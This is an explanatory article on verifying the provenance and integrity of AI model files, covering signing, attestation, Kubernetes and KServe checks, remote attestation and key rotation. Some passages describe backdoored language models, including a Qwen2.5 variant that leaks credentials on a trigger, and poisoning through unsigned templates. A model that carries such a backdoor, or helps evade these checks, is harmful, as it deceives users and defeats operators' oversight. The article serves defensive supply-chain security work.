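Researchers at Bloom Security carried out the full attack on their own package. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. The count excludes names that GitHub blocks from reuse, as it does for some popular repositories. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw.

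A release published this way had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that the attestation names the repository the project should come from. If the project has moved, this check works for users who know its new name. But if a user wrote the old name into a rule before the move, the attacker's repository, which has the old name, would match the rule exactly.

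A rule based on the permanent number would have detected the change. In June 2026, GitHub described an identity format that joins a name to an immutable ID, which would let a verifier check both together.

GitHub announced its fix on 2 October, nearly four months after confirming Bloom's report. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless someone publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not state whether it had also tied older configurations to permanent identities, though these configurations probably carry the most risk because their repositories have had the most time to move. Bloom reports the same weakness in npm's connection to GitLab, a rival to GitHub.

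### When the right signer publishes malware

Even a perfect rule for whose signature counts will accept a malicious release if the attacker can get the right signer to sign it. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which makes a popular Python package for computer vision. The attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases, which stayed online for over 12 hours, according to HiddenLayer. The attacker altered the package's code and not a model, so this is a software case.

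PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes a two-round attack on a software project. In the first round, the attacker tampered with a cache that the project used when building releases on GitHub. The project's real workflow then built the malicious package, published it and produced valid attestations. In the second, the attacker used an old access token that the project had never revoked to upload more releases, which had no attestations.

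Ultralytics' chief executive claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket reports that William Woodruff disagreed, pointing out that the attestations were valid and blaming the project's build setup. Woodruff's company helped build the signing system, so he was defending its work, but the evidence supports him. The attestations correctly showed that the project's workflow had published the attack's first releases.

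They also made the investigation much easier. Investigators could see from the attestations and Sigstore's log that the first releases had come through the workflow and not from a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to have come from the source repository or the build, and investigators later traced it to the cache. In the second round, the missing attestations and the lack of matching activity in the repository suggested that the attacker had used a stolen token.

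If users' software had required an attestation from the project's workflow, it would have blocked the second round but not the first. PyPI expects attacks like the second to become less effective once installation tools record where a package's releases should come from.

Attackers have since used the first method again. On 4 August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used JavaScript library, and published malicious versions with valid provenance. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* says the attack eventually spread to more than 1,280 packages. In September, an attacker with write access to a smaller package's repository rewrote its release workflow and used it to publish malware. The attestation is still in Sigstore's log and identifies the attacker's exact change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm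 Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

A model publisher could make this harder by requiring two signatures, one from the pipeline and one from a release manager with a separate account. An attacker who took over only one account would then lack the second signature. This requirement might not have stopped the first compromised Ultralytics releases, because a manager who reviewed only the source code would have found nothing wrong.

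### Models made from other models

Many people run a model that someone has modified since its original release. Fine-tuning, merging, quantising and converting all change the files, so the original signature no longer verifies. Under CoSAI's division of roles into producers, consumers and distributors, whoever makes such a change must sign the result as its producer. Northlake's translator might go through three such steps:

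1. **Fine-tuning.** A medical software company verifies Northlake's signature, trains the model further on clinical letters, and signs the new version. Northlake shouldn't sign it, because it had no part in that training.
2. **Merging.** A university researcher averages the medical model's weights with those of a legal version that a law firm made from the same original. The researcher verifies both models and signs the merged one.
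3. **Quantising.** A volunteer verifies the merged model, quantises it to run on a laptop, and signs the smaller copy.

The researcher could have made and signed the smaller copy instead, which would have given users one fewer person to trust. If a hub does the conversion, it should sign the copy, because it has become a producer too.

Each signature should also cover a statement of what went into the model. Write M₂ for the merged model and M₃ for the quantised copy. The volunteer signs

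(output: H(M₃), input: H(M₂), step: quantise to 4 bits).

The researcher's statement has H(M₂) as its output and the digests of the medical and legal models as its inputs. A verifier can start from the file on her laptop and work backwards, checking each signature and matching each input to the output of an earlier statement, until she reaches Northlake's original. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool signs only file digests, so producers who want a chain have to create these statements separately.

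The chain shows her who claims to have done what, but not whether they did it. Repeating the volunteer's conversion could expose a false statement, but outsiders can rarely repeat the fine-tuning because it is expensive and they don't have the clinical letters.

She therefore already needs rules for five signers: Northlake, the medical company, the law firm, the researcher and the volunteer. If each had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of being dishonest or hacked, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. CoSAI suggests that producers check the claims they receive and pass them on in their own attestations. A user could then rely on the researcher to have checked the medical and legal models, which is less work but doesn't protect her if the researcher was careless.

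Real chains will often have gaps. If the law firm never signed its model, the researcher can record the digest but can't prove who made the files. The verifier then has to reject the merged model or accept an ancestor of unknown origin. CoSAI expects organisations to need a fallback for suppliers who provide only basic signatures.

Without a chain, people rely on names. In a post on Hugging Face, bartowski, who uploads quantised models, announced a switch to names that include the original author. The post gives the example of a model called Qwen2.6, which could be a release from Qwen or someone's fine-tune of Qwen2.5, named that for fun. The new names are clearer, but a dishonest uploader can still put "Qwen" in a model's name.

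### Should registries sign as well?

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, a 2026 proposal by Alan McCann, would have registries add their own signature to everything they distribute. The publisher signs a package. The registry then checks that signature, recomputes the digest, confirms that the publisher may use the package's name, and signs a dated record of the result. Users configure their software with the registry responsible for each group of names and a fingerprint of that registry's key. The software rejects packages from anywhere else.

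McCann wants to stop dependency confusion. Suppose an insurer keeps a private model called `acme/claims` on an internal hub, and its software searches both that hub and a public one. If an attacker uploads a model with the same name and a higher version number to the public hub, the software picks the attacker's model because of its higher version number.

A rule that specified the insurer's signer would also stop this attack. The registry's signature adds more protection if the attacker has stolen the publisher's key. The attacker can then sign as the insurer and upload the model to the public hub, but the insurer's software will reject it because the internal hub never signed it. The date also helps with bare-key signatures, which have no reliable date of their own.

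But the attacker may be able to use a stolen login to upload to the internal hub as well. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's signature is the same whether an upload came from the real publisher or a thief. The registry's signature also shows only that the registry accepted the file at some point. It doesn't prove which site supplied a given copy, because a mirror can pass on the file with both signatures intact.

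McCann's evidence is fairly weak. He compares eight software registries and finds that none combines compulsory publisher signatures, registry identities, compulsory registry signatures and enforcement by users' software. That conclusion may be right, but his table lists npm as having neither a registry identity nor registry signatures. According to Nesbitt, npm versions published with provenance also come with an attestation signed by a registry key included in Sigstore's root.

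He also offers a proof that a successful attack requires both a change to the user's configuration and the registry's private key:

P(attack) ≤ P(configuration compromised) × P(key stolen).

He assumes that nobody can steal the key, which makes the result zero. Even without that assumption, the bound doesn't seem to hold for the basic design, because the configuration file contains the registry's fingerprint. An attacker who can edit the file can replace it with a malicious registry's fingerprint without needing the real key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate protected file, which would fix this as long as the attacker couldn't edit both.

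In McCann's tests, verification took one or two milliseconds, but the packages were tiny (the four-part project he timed had 812 bytes of source). The timings are therefore of little use for estimating how long a model would take to verify, since hashing takes nearly all the time for a model. His format also compresses the contents, which would waste time on a model because, as Kliukovkin notes, weights hardly compress. The only case study is McCann's own platform, and the design has no way to revoke a stolen key.

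An organisation can get much of the benefit with existing tools by signing the models it approves, as the hospital does. If someone stole IBM's signing login and released a malicious Granite model, the hospital's workstations would reject it unless the hospital's own team had approved it.

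## Checking a model before it runs

A rule about signers protects the hospital only if some program applies it before the model loads. Publishers mostly leave this check to the user. IBM's instructions for Granite, for example, have users download the files, make sure that nobody has added or changed any, and run the verification command by hand. That works for one engineer with a laptop, but an organisation that starts new copies of a model all day, on whichever machines are free, needs software that checks every copy and blocks any that fail.

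Testing a model's behavior is no substitute for checking its provenance. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model leaked project credentials when the trigger appeared. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A tester who never uses the trigger will probably notice nothing, but either change gives the file a different digest. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior".

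### Which component sees the files

Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature at every step, including when it reaches a hub and when someone selects it for deployment. Each check covers the files only as they are at that moment, and the files can change after someone selects the model and before it runs.

Many organisations run their models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Take a hospital that uses KServe, the model-serving platform, to run Northlake's translator on such a cluster, with the model's files in a cloud storage bucket. Starting a copy takes four steps:

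1. An administrator or an automatic scaling tool requests a new copy and gives the bucket's address.
2. The cluster's admission software inspects the request and accepts or rejects it.
3. Kubernetes picks a machine, where a KServe program called the storage initializer downloads the files.
4. The model server loads the files into memory and starts answering requests.

Admission seems like the natural place to check a model because clusters already check ordinary software there. That software is packaged in container images, which a request can identify by digest. An admission tool such as Kyverno checks the signature for that digest, and the component that later downloads the image accepts only bytes that match the digest.

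A request for the translator contains only the bucket's address. Someone who can write to the bucket could replace the model between steps 2 and 3, and the approval would still stand. Kliukovkin acknowledges that admission software could look up the address and check a signature before approving the request. However, the files could still change before the download. Only a component that handles the downloaded bytes can rule out a swap.

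KServe has four ways of getting a model, and Kliukovkin found that admission software can vouch for the files in only two of them:

| How the model arrives | What downloads it | Can admission software tie its approval to the files? |
|---|---|---|
| Container image, run beside the model server | Container runtime | Yes |
| Container image, mounted as a read-only volume | Kubernetes, through the runtime | Yes |
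| Container image, unpacked by KServe | Storage initializer | No |
| Loose files from a bucket or hub | Storage initializer | No |

The third row is easy to get wrong. The model is in an image, but KServe passes the image's name to the storage initializer as an ordinary setting, which admission tools don't recognise as an image. The second row also needs care because current tools require custom configuration to find images mounted as volumes.

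Packaging every model as an image would let admission software check it. Loading is also much faster when a machine already has the image. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140 GB model was ready in 11.7 seconds from a mounted image, compared with about 41 minutes when KServe downloaded it from a bucket again. However, the first download of the image took about twice as long as the bucket download. Someone also has to repackage each model, and models are still usually stored as loose files. The storage initializer should check those.

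### The KServe proposal and its cost

Kliukovkin has proposed adding such a check to KServe. An administrator would specify an expected digest, a signature policy or both. The storage initializer would check the downloaded files against these before the model server could use them. KServe already decrypts encrypted models at this point, so the proposal extends an existing step. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026, and it isn't clear whether they have merged it since.

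An exact digest must be updated for every release, while a signature policy accepts new releases but must specify the model's name and version as well as the signer. For a model with many files, the expected digest is computed over the manifest.

Hashing 140 GB sounds slow, and the main practical question was how much it would delay startup. Kliukovkin timed a plain download, a download with hashing as the bytes arrived, and a download followed by a separate hashing pass:

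| Model size | Download only | Hashing during download | Separate pass afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s (less than 0.1% difference) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because one processor core can hash data faster than it arrives. A separate pass has to read everything again. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so the 14 GB model was probably still in memory for the second pass, while the 140 GB model had to be read back from disk.

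The 53% figure probably depends on the test setup. The storage server ran on the same machine, with a disk rated at about 131 MB per second, so downloading 140 GB meant reading it from that disk and writing it back. The separate hashing pass then read it again, which should add about half to the time. If the files came from another machine, the local disk would only write them during the download. A separate pass could then nearly double the time if the disk were the bottleneck, or add very little if the network were much slower than the disk. Hashing during the download takes less time in both cases.

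A hash of the arriving bytes won't reveal an error that occurs as the machine writes them to disk, but a separate pass over the saved file might.

The experiment used one machine and a local store, so it did not measure downloads over a busy network. It timed only the hashing, not the signature check. Meiklejohn and colleagues' figure of about 6 milliseconds suggests that the signature calculation is fast, but any network request to fetch a newer root would take longer. Kliukovkin discloses that he wrote both the proposal and the study, and he has published the test code and raw data so that others can repeat the measurements.

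Memory may be a bigger practical problem than hashing. In the tests, Kubernetes kept killing the storage initializer as it handled the 140 GB model, until Kliukovkin quadrupled the initializer's memory limit. An administrator who turned on verification without raising the limit could easily mistake these failures for a fault in the verifier.

The design also doesn't fully protect the verified files after the check, because other programs in the same pod (the group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) may be able to change the volume that holds them. If the model server crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the initializer again, so the server reloads the files without a new check. Kliukovkin's design makes the volume read-only for the model server and assumes that administrators keep untrusted programs out of the pod.

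### Why a missing signature has to block the model

An attacker can easily bypass a verifier that accepts unsigned models. NVIDIA, for instance, publishes each signature alongside its model. If the hospital copies both to a bucket, an attacker who can alter the weights there can also delete the signature. Any other failure that lets the model through creates the same weakness. If the initializer lets the model load when it can't reach the trust root, the attacker only has to block that connection. In the KServe proposal's strict mode, a missing signature, an unreachable root or a crash in the verifier therefore stops the model from starting, just as a mismatch does.

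The proposal also has a warning mode, which starts the model even if it fails the check and records the failure as a status message, an event and a metric. These records may help staff find the problem later, but by then the altered model has been answering requests. Kliukovkin describes the mode as a temporary step for existing systems and states that it does not guarantee integrity. Administrators can use it to find out which models would fail before they start blocking them.

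Administrators could make that change one team at a time, because the proposal lets each part of the cluster have its own setting. Only someone with cluster-wide permissions can change a setting. Otherwise a team in a hurry could switch back to warning mode without anyone noticing.

Blocking makes outages more likely. If the hospital normally runs ten copies of the translator and needs thirty on a busy morning, an unreachable root could leave it with ten. Copies already running would continue, because the check happens only at startup. An attacker with access to the bucket could stop new copies from starting by changing a single byte, but they could cause much the same outage by deleting the weights, so blocking doesn't give them much extra power. Dependence on the root, however, is a new risk. The hospital can make outages less likely by keeping a current copy of the root inside the cluster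 and the last approved version of the model somewhere the attacker can't write.

Microsoft and NVIDIA are less strict about unsigned models. According to Help Net Security, their guidance is to record the model's integrity as an open risk, which leaves a company free to run it. Blocking every model without a publisher's signature would rule out many useful ones. The hospital can combine the two approaches because its security team already signs the copies it approves. The team can record the risk before signing, and the cluster can block any model without the hospital's signature.

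### The Sigstore operator

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced the model-validation operator, a program that adds signature checks to a Kubernetes cluster without changes to KServe. An administrator writes a rule with the model's location, its signature file and the expected signer, then labels each pod that uses the model. When someone creates a labelled pod, the operator inserts a small container that runs the standard model-signing tool and has to finish before anything else in the pod starts. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

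The operator's weak point is that it ignores pods without the label. Adding the label to an existing pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. If a developer forgets the label, the model runs unchecked and no error message appears. An organisation that relies on the operator should therefore have its admission software reject any model-serving pod that lacks the label. Admission software can do this reliably because the label is part of the request.

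A pod's settings can also weaken its check. According to Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller* documentation, they override the administrator's rule and can exclude particular paths or allow unsigned files. Someone with permission to create pods could therefore leave a changed template out of the check. Excluding paths may be convenient for a pod that writes logs into the model's folder, but on a shared cluster these overrides give too much control to the people the rule is supposed to constrain.

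The operator can repeat the check at intervals, such as every ten minutes, which partly covers changes made after startup. If a later check fails, it logs the error, keeps running, and reports the failure through Kubernetes' readiness signal. Kubernetes normally stops sending requests to a pod that isn't ready, so the failure may take the model out of service. With a ten-minute interval, an altered model could still answer requests for up to ten minutes, plus the time the check takes.

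The operator works only on files already on a mounted volume. Kliukovkin points out that it doesn't handle KServe's storage addresses or download process and can't check files against an expected digest. He has an interest in the comparison because he is proposing the alternative, but Sigstore also lists mounted volumes as the current scope.

Sigstore called the first version of the operator a proof of concept, and the project's documentation still describes it as early-stage. Red Hat nonetheless distributes it through its product catalogue. A company that wants to start checking models now could reasonably use the operator, provided somebody tests what happens when the label, the signature or the rule is missing.

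### Files outside the signature

A check in the right place can still miss a change if it doesn't cover every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a 2026 paper on attacks through unsigned files, tested harmless stand-ins for malicious behaviour, such as inserting a banner or changing a disclaimer. The tests altered only the templates and configuration surrounding the weights.

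In the main test of five models, the altered behaviour appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the weights but not the altered files. This drop is weak evidence that partial signing helps, because the hidden trigger worked every time and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* attributes values below 100% to how the test displayed, parsed and filtered the outputs.

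Some proposed formats don't close this gap on their own. An Internet-Draft by Sharif defines a "Model Weight Signature" over the hash of the weight tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the model. A verifier who relied on that signature alone would accept the right weights with an altered template. An OMS signature over the whole release closes the gap, as long as the verifier doesn't exclude any files.

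Even when the whole package is signed, the verifier needs a rule for which signers to trust, because the attacker in the paper publishes a modified package and could sign all of it. Companies write many of their own templates and processing scripts, which no model publisher will sign. They have to sign these themselves, along with the model, or check them as part of their ordinary software.

### Checking the weights as they load

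A model's files can change after they pass a download check, whether through a disk fault, an intruder or a dishonest employee. *Sentry* cites an intern's sabotage of internal models at ByteDance. Checking the model each time it enters memory would catch tampering with the stored files, but the check would have to be fast.

Some large systems also pose a technical obstacle because they send weights straight from storage to the GPU, the processor that runs the model, bypassing the computer's main processor. Most people use hashing tools that run on the main processor, so a conventional check would have to copy the weights into main memory, an extra step that these systems are designed to avoid.

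*Sentry* moves the check to the GPU. It hashes the model in GPU memory, compares the result with the signed digests, and verifies the signature. A GPU performs thousands of small calculations at once, but an ordinary hash processes a file in order, with each step waiting for the one before. Sentry therefore divides the model into blocks that the GPU can hash separately. One way to combine the results is a Merkle tree. The other is a lattice hash, which adds them together:

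L = Σ h(i, Mᵢ) mod 2ᵈ,

where Mᵢ is block i, h is a function that produces a list of d-bit numbers, and the addition happens separately at each place in the list. Including the position i matters because addition gives the same total in any order, so without it an attacker could rearrange the blocks. The GPU can add the results as they become available. If fine-tuning changes only block k, the new total is the old one minus h(k, Mₖ) plus the hash of the replacement, and nobody has to hash the other blocks again.

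At best, Sentry ran 269 times faster than a baseline on the main processor for models and 180 times faster for datasets, but the baseline may have been slow. In the paper, the main processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, which is roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second at four bytes per parameter. Kliukovkin's separate pass over 14 GB took about 13 seconds, or around 1 GB per second on one core. A well-tuned conventional tool would narrow the gap, although it still couldn't check data that bypasses the main processor.

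Sentry can also sign models, but it copies the private key into GPU memory to do so, which rules out hardware tokens designed never to release their keys. A publisher could sign elsewhere and use Sentry only for checking, as long as the signature included digests that Sentry could reproduce.

The check assumes that the machine running it is secure, since an intruder who controls the machine could replace the verifier. It covers only what reaches the GPU, usually the weights. The tokenizer and the conversation template stay on the main processor, so they need a separate check. For most organisations, verifying the whole release during the download seems the better first step. Checking at load is worth adding where many people can write to the storage or where a model stays on disk for months.

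### When someone else runs the model

People who use a model through an online service don't have its files, so they can't hash them. They could ask the provider to verify the model, but a dishonest provider could claim to have done so while running a cheaper one.

Remote attestation replaces that claim with evidence from the processor. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. A user's software can ask for evidence of what is running there:

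1. The user's software sends a random number, r.
2. The processor hashes the program in the protected area to get a measurement, m.
3. It signs m and r together, using a key tied to that chip.
4. The user's software checks that signature against the chip maker's root, confirms that r is the number it sent, and compares m with the measurement it expects.

The random number prevents the provider from sending old evidence. The signature shows that the evidence came from a genuine chip, as long as the key has never left the chip.

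This arrangement depends on a root built into hardware. A draft by the IRTF, an internet research body, describes how manufacturers install identity keys in devices, which then use the associated certificates when signing evidence. Users can't choose a different root for a given chip, and only a few companies make suitable processors. One of them, NVIDIA, also signs models that run on its GPUs and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so a user could rely on it for the hub, the signature and the hardware.

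A measurement of the program doesn't automatically identify the weights. If the program will load any model, the evidence shows only that this program was running. The program therefore has to check the model's digest or signature, or include the digest in the evidence. The user then relies on two roots, one for the model's publisher and one for the chip.

The GPU also needs protection because it does most of the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways to protect it. One uses a GPU with its own protected mode, and the other extends the main processor's protected area to the GPU.

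In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling where a model can run. It is mainly for model builders who want to give customers a copy of a model without letting them extract the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how it works. The builder encrypts the weights and sets conditions for the machine that may decrypt them. When a customer starts the model, a service called a key broker issues a single-use challenge. The hardware returns signed evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement and a temporary encryption key. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether any have been revoked, and whether the evidence is fresh. If every check passes, it encrypts the model's key so that only that protected program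 can use it.

A failed check here automatically blocks the model because the weights stay encrypted, and the customer can't switch the system to warning mode. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar system in which a broker releases keys only after attestation. That system doesn't protect against flaws in the application, attacks on availability, or problems with networks and storage outside the protected area.

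OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. All 91 public tests pass, but they use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The tests show that the code follows the protocol, but a developer would need to test a particular server to find out whether the protection works there.

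Even a successful hardware test can't rule out a stolen chip key. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have carried out physical attacks on confidential computing chips. Someone who extracted the right signing key could run their own program on an unprotected computer and sign evidence describing the approved program. The broker would find a valid signature and release the model's key. Cutting off access afterwards wouldn't help much, because the attacker could already have copied the decrypted weights.

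A dishonest provider with an extracted key could run an altered model and produce evidence that it was running the original, with a certificate chain that led to the real chip maker. The publisher's signature on the original model would still be valid, but the user could not tell that a different model had produced the replies.

OPAQUE (2026) has announced TRACE, a common format for evidence about which software and policies were in place when a model ran. A shared format would make evidence from different manufacturers easier to compare, but trusting that evidence would still depend on the manufacturers' keys.

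Cryptographic proofs could remove the reliance on a chip maker's root. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes one such system, which proves that a specific model produced a specific reply. The provider first computes a commitment to the weights, much like the one that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed for training data. This took about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each reply, the provider then generates a proof that the user can check against the commitment.

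A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs required about 72 times as much work per GPU as running the model normally, so proving every reply would be impractical for most providers. Proving one reply in 100 would add about 72% to the computing work. This could expose a provider that often substituted another model, if the provider couldn't predict which replies it would have to prove.

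FlashProve is a prototype, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all match. Users also need to know that the commitment belongs to the model they asked for. A provider could commit to a cheaper model and produce valid proofs for it. The model's publisher could prevent this by signing the commitment, but users would need an authentic root to check that signature.

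## Replacing a root and withdrawing trust

A hospital may still be running Northlake's translator in ten years. By then Northlake will probably have changed its signing key several times, and the signing algorithm it used may no longer be safe. Trust in a key can end because the publisher replaces it on schedule, someone steals it, the certificate authority above it fails, or its algorithm becomes easier to break.

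| Event | Who must act | What becomes of models already signed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned rotation | The publisher or the root's keyholders, then verifiers | They stay valid if verifiers keep the old public key for old releases |
| Stolen publisher key | The publisher, then every verifier | Those with a trusted date before the theft stay valid, and the publisher re-signs the rest |
| Failed authority or root | Whoever maintains the verifiers' list of roots, then every publisher under that root | Publishers re-sign them under another root, unless a trusted date places them before the failure |
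| Weakened algorithm | Publishers, verifiers, authorities, logs and timestamp services | Publishers re-sign them before forgery becomes practical |

### Planned rotation

Suppose Northlake signs with a bare key and replaces it every two years. It could make the change like this:

1. In January, Northlake generates a new key pair and signs the new public key with the old private key.
2. Verifiers check that signature and add the new key, so they now accept both.
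3. In April, Northlake starts signing releases with the new key.
4. In May, verifiers stop accepting the old key for new releases, and Northlake destroys the old private key.

The gap between January and April gives verifiers time to install the new key. If Northlake switched to the new key on the first day, its genuine releases would fail the check at every site that hadn't installed it, and staff might turn the check off. A root's keyholders follow the same pattern with TUF, using the old keys to sign the file that introduces the new ones.

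After May, verifiers should accept the old key only for releases that Northlake signed before the change, so their software has to compare the signing date with the key's end date. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-54787* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, Sigstore's library for the Go programming language, which ignored the expiry dates that developers set for long-lived keys. Someone who obtained an expired key could therefore sign new files that verifiers would accept. Version 1.2.1 fixed the flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-54787*, the package in its "trixie" release was still vulnerable, while newer releases had the fix. Destroying the old private key protects even verifiers whose software has this kind of bug.

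Bare-key signatures have no trusted date, so Northlake would do better to re-sign the models still in use. If it has kept an authentic copy of each manifest, it doesn't have to hash the weights again, because the digests haven't changed.

Replacing a root is slower when it is in hardware. Secure Boot, a feature of most Windows PCs, checks the software that starts the operating system against certificates in the computer's firmware. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, with expiry dates from June to October 2026, and issued replacements in 2023. Windows updates can install the new certificates on many machines, but some need a firmware update from the manufacturer first. A PC that misses the change still starts, but it can't use later fixes to the startup software if Microsoft signs them only under the new certificates, so it becomes less secure over time.

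MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that hardware roots may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and told operators to plan to replace the equipment where necessary. Anyone who relies on a processor's built-in key for remote attestation should ask, before buying the processor, whether that key can be updated.

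### A stolen publisher key

If a thief copies Northlake's private key, Northlake has to act quickly and in roughly this order:

1. It stops signing and cuts off access to the key.
2. It works out the earliest date on which the thief could have used the key.
3. It asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate from that date, and warns verifiers through a channel that doesn't depend on the stolen key.
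4. It generates a new key on a clean machine and gets a new certificate.
5. It compares its published models with clean copies and re-signs those that need it.

The comparison in step 5 matters because Northlake might otherwise put a genuine new signature on a model that the thief had altered.

A trusted timestamp reduces the number of models that need re-signing. To get one, the publisher sends a digest of its signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs the digest together with the current time. If the signature is s, the time is t and the authority's private key is skₜ, the timestamp is

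T = Sign(skₜ, H(s) ‖ t).

The publisher can write any date it likes into its own files, but it can't choose t. Suppose Northlake's certificate is valid for all of 2026 and the theft unfolds as follows:

| Date | Event | Result once Northlake revokes from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Northlake signs version 2.1 and gets a timestamp | Still valid |
| 3 March | A thief copies the private key | |
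| 5 March | Northlake signs version 2.2 and gets a timestamp | Rejected, although it is genuine |
| 9 March | The thief signs a doctored copy of 2.1, writes "10 February" in its files and gets a timestamp | Rejected, because the timestamp gives 9 March |
| 20 March | Northlake discovers the theft and revokes the certificate with effect from 1 March | |
| 22 March | Northlake re-signs version 2.2 with its new key | Valid |

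The verifier accepts a signature under the old certificate only if its timestamp t is before 1 March. It must also reject any signature without a timestamp, because otherwise the thief could avoid this check by leaving the timestamp out.

Northlake chose 1 March as the cut-off to leave a margin, because the first intrusion in its records was on 3 March. If the thief had got in on 25 February, anything they signed and timestamped before 1 March would still pass verification. An earlier cut-off would be safer, but Northlake would have to re-sign more genuine releases. The timestamp authority also needs its own root, and Northlake shouldn't run the service on the same systems as its signing key.

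Publishers who make OMS signatures with bare keys or ordinary certificates have to add a timestamp separately and give verifiers software that checks it.

With keyless signing, the thief steals a login instead of a key. Sigstore's certificates are short-lived so that they don't need to be revoked, but a thief with the login can get new ones, and signatures made under them have genuine dates. Northlake has to recover the account, search the public logs for entries it didn't make, and publish the digests of the malicious files. Verifiers can then block those digests or reject everything the account signed between 3 and 20 March.

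Once Northlake has recovered the account, the thief's old certificates should be useless, because the log would show that any new signature was made after they expired. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923*, an advisory on an earlier flaw in Sigstore's Python library, adds that the new log entry would be evidence of the attempt.

Publishers sometimes have to replace a key without knowing whether anyone stole it. In August 2026, Mozilla replaced a key for some Firefox and Thunderbird release files after someone accidentally saved an unencrypted copy in a private GitHub repository. According to The Space Lab's *Mozilla Rotates Firefox and Thunderbird GPG Key After Private GitHub Exposure* (2026), only a small internal group could open the repository, and its members already had legitimate access to the key. The available audit records showed no sign of an intruder. Mozilla revoked the key anyway, which seems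 right, because the lack of such a sign is weak evidence that nobody stole the key, and replacing it was fairly easy.

This was ordinary software, but replacing a model publisher's key would also require more work from some users than others. Most Firefox users did not have to do anything. Fedora 43 and later could fetch the new key during the next update, with the user confirming its fingerprint. On older Fedora releases and several other Linux distributions, administrators might have to delete the old key before importing the new one, or later updates could fail verification. Because that failure looks much like an attack, a publisher that replaces a key should post the new fingerprint in several places before users start seeing errors.

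### eMudhra's guessable keys

A failed certificate authority is a bigger problem because it affects publishers who did nothing wrong. The best recent test of built-in roots came on the web, when eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, created eight keys that anyone could guess.

The keys belonged to intermediate certificates, which let an authority issue certificates without using its root key each time. On the elliptic curve that eMudhra used, a private key is a whole number k, and the public key is

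Q = kG,

where G is a fixed point that everyone knows and kG means adding G to itself k times. Someone who has Q and G can't feasibly work out k if it is a random number more than 100 digits long. But all eight of eMudhra's numbers were below 256. An attacker only had to calculate G, 2G, 3G and so on until one matched Q.

*Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the full list: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The security researcher Helme recovered the keys himself from the public certificates in less than a second on his laptop (*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, 2026).

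Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* gives the sequence:

- **30 April 2025:** eMudhra generates a batch of 24 intermediates, eight of them with weak keys. Six are for websites and two are for signing code. In May, another authority, Sectigo, also signs the eight.
- **17 October 2026:** A researcher known as Wayne finds the flaw while checking a public database of certificate authorities. He signs a message with each key as proof and reports it to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra. Chrome and Firefox block the certificates the same day.
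- **18 October:** eMudhra revokes them.
- **19 October:** Apple blocks them.
- **20 October:** Microsoft blocks them, and Mozilla makes the incident public.

eMudhra blamed a faulty script at its key ceremony. The script produced a second, weaker set of keys with labels much like those of the good ones, and staff chose the weak set when they prepared the certificates. The company had used certified hardware security modules, and two independent audits missed the mistake, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Säkerhetsbrist skakar förtroendet för TLS-certifikat*. Secure hardware prevents someone from copying a key, but that is no help if they can guess it. Testing each new public key against the first few thousand multiples of G would have taken almost no time, and anyone who sets up a root for models could add this test to the ceremony.

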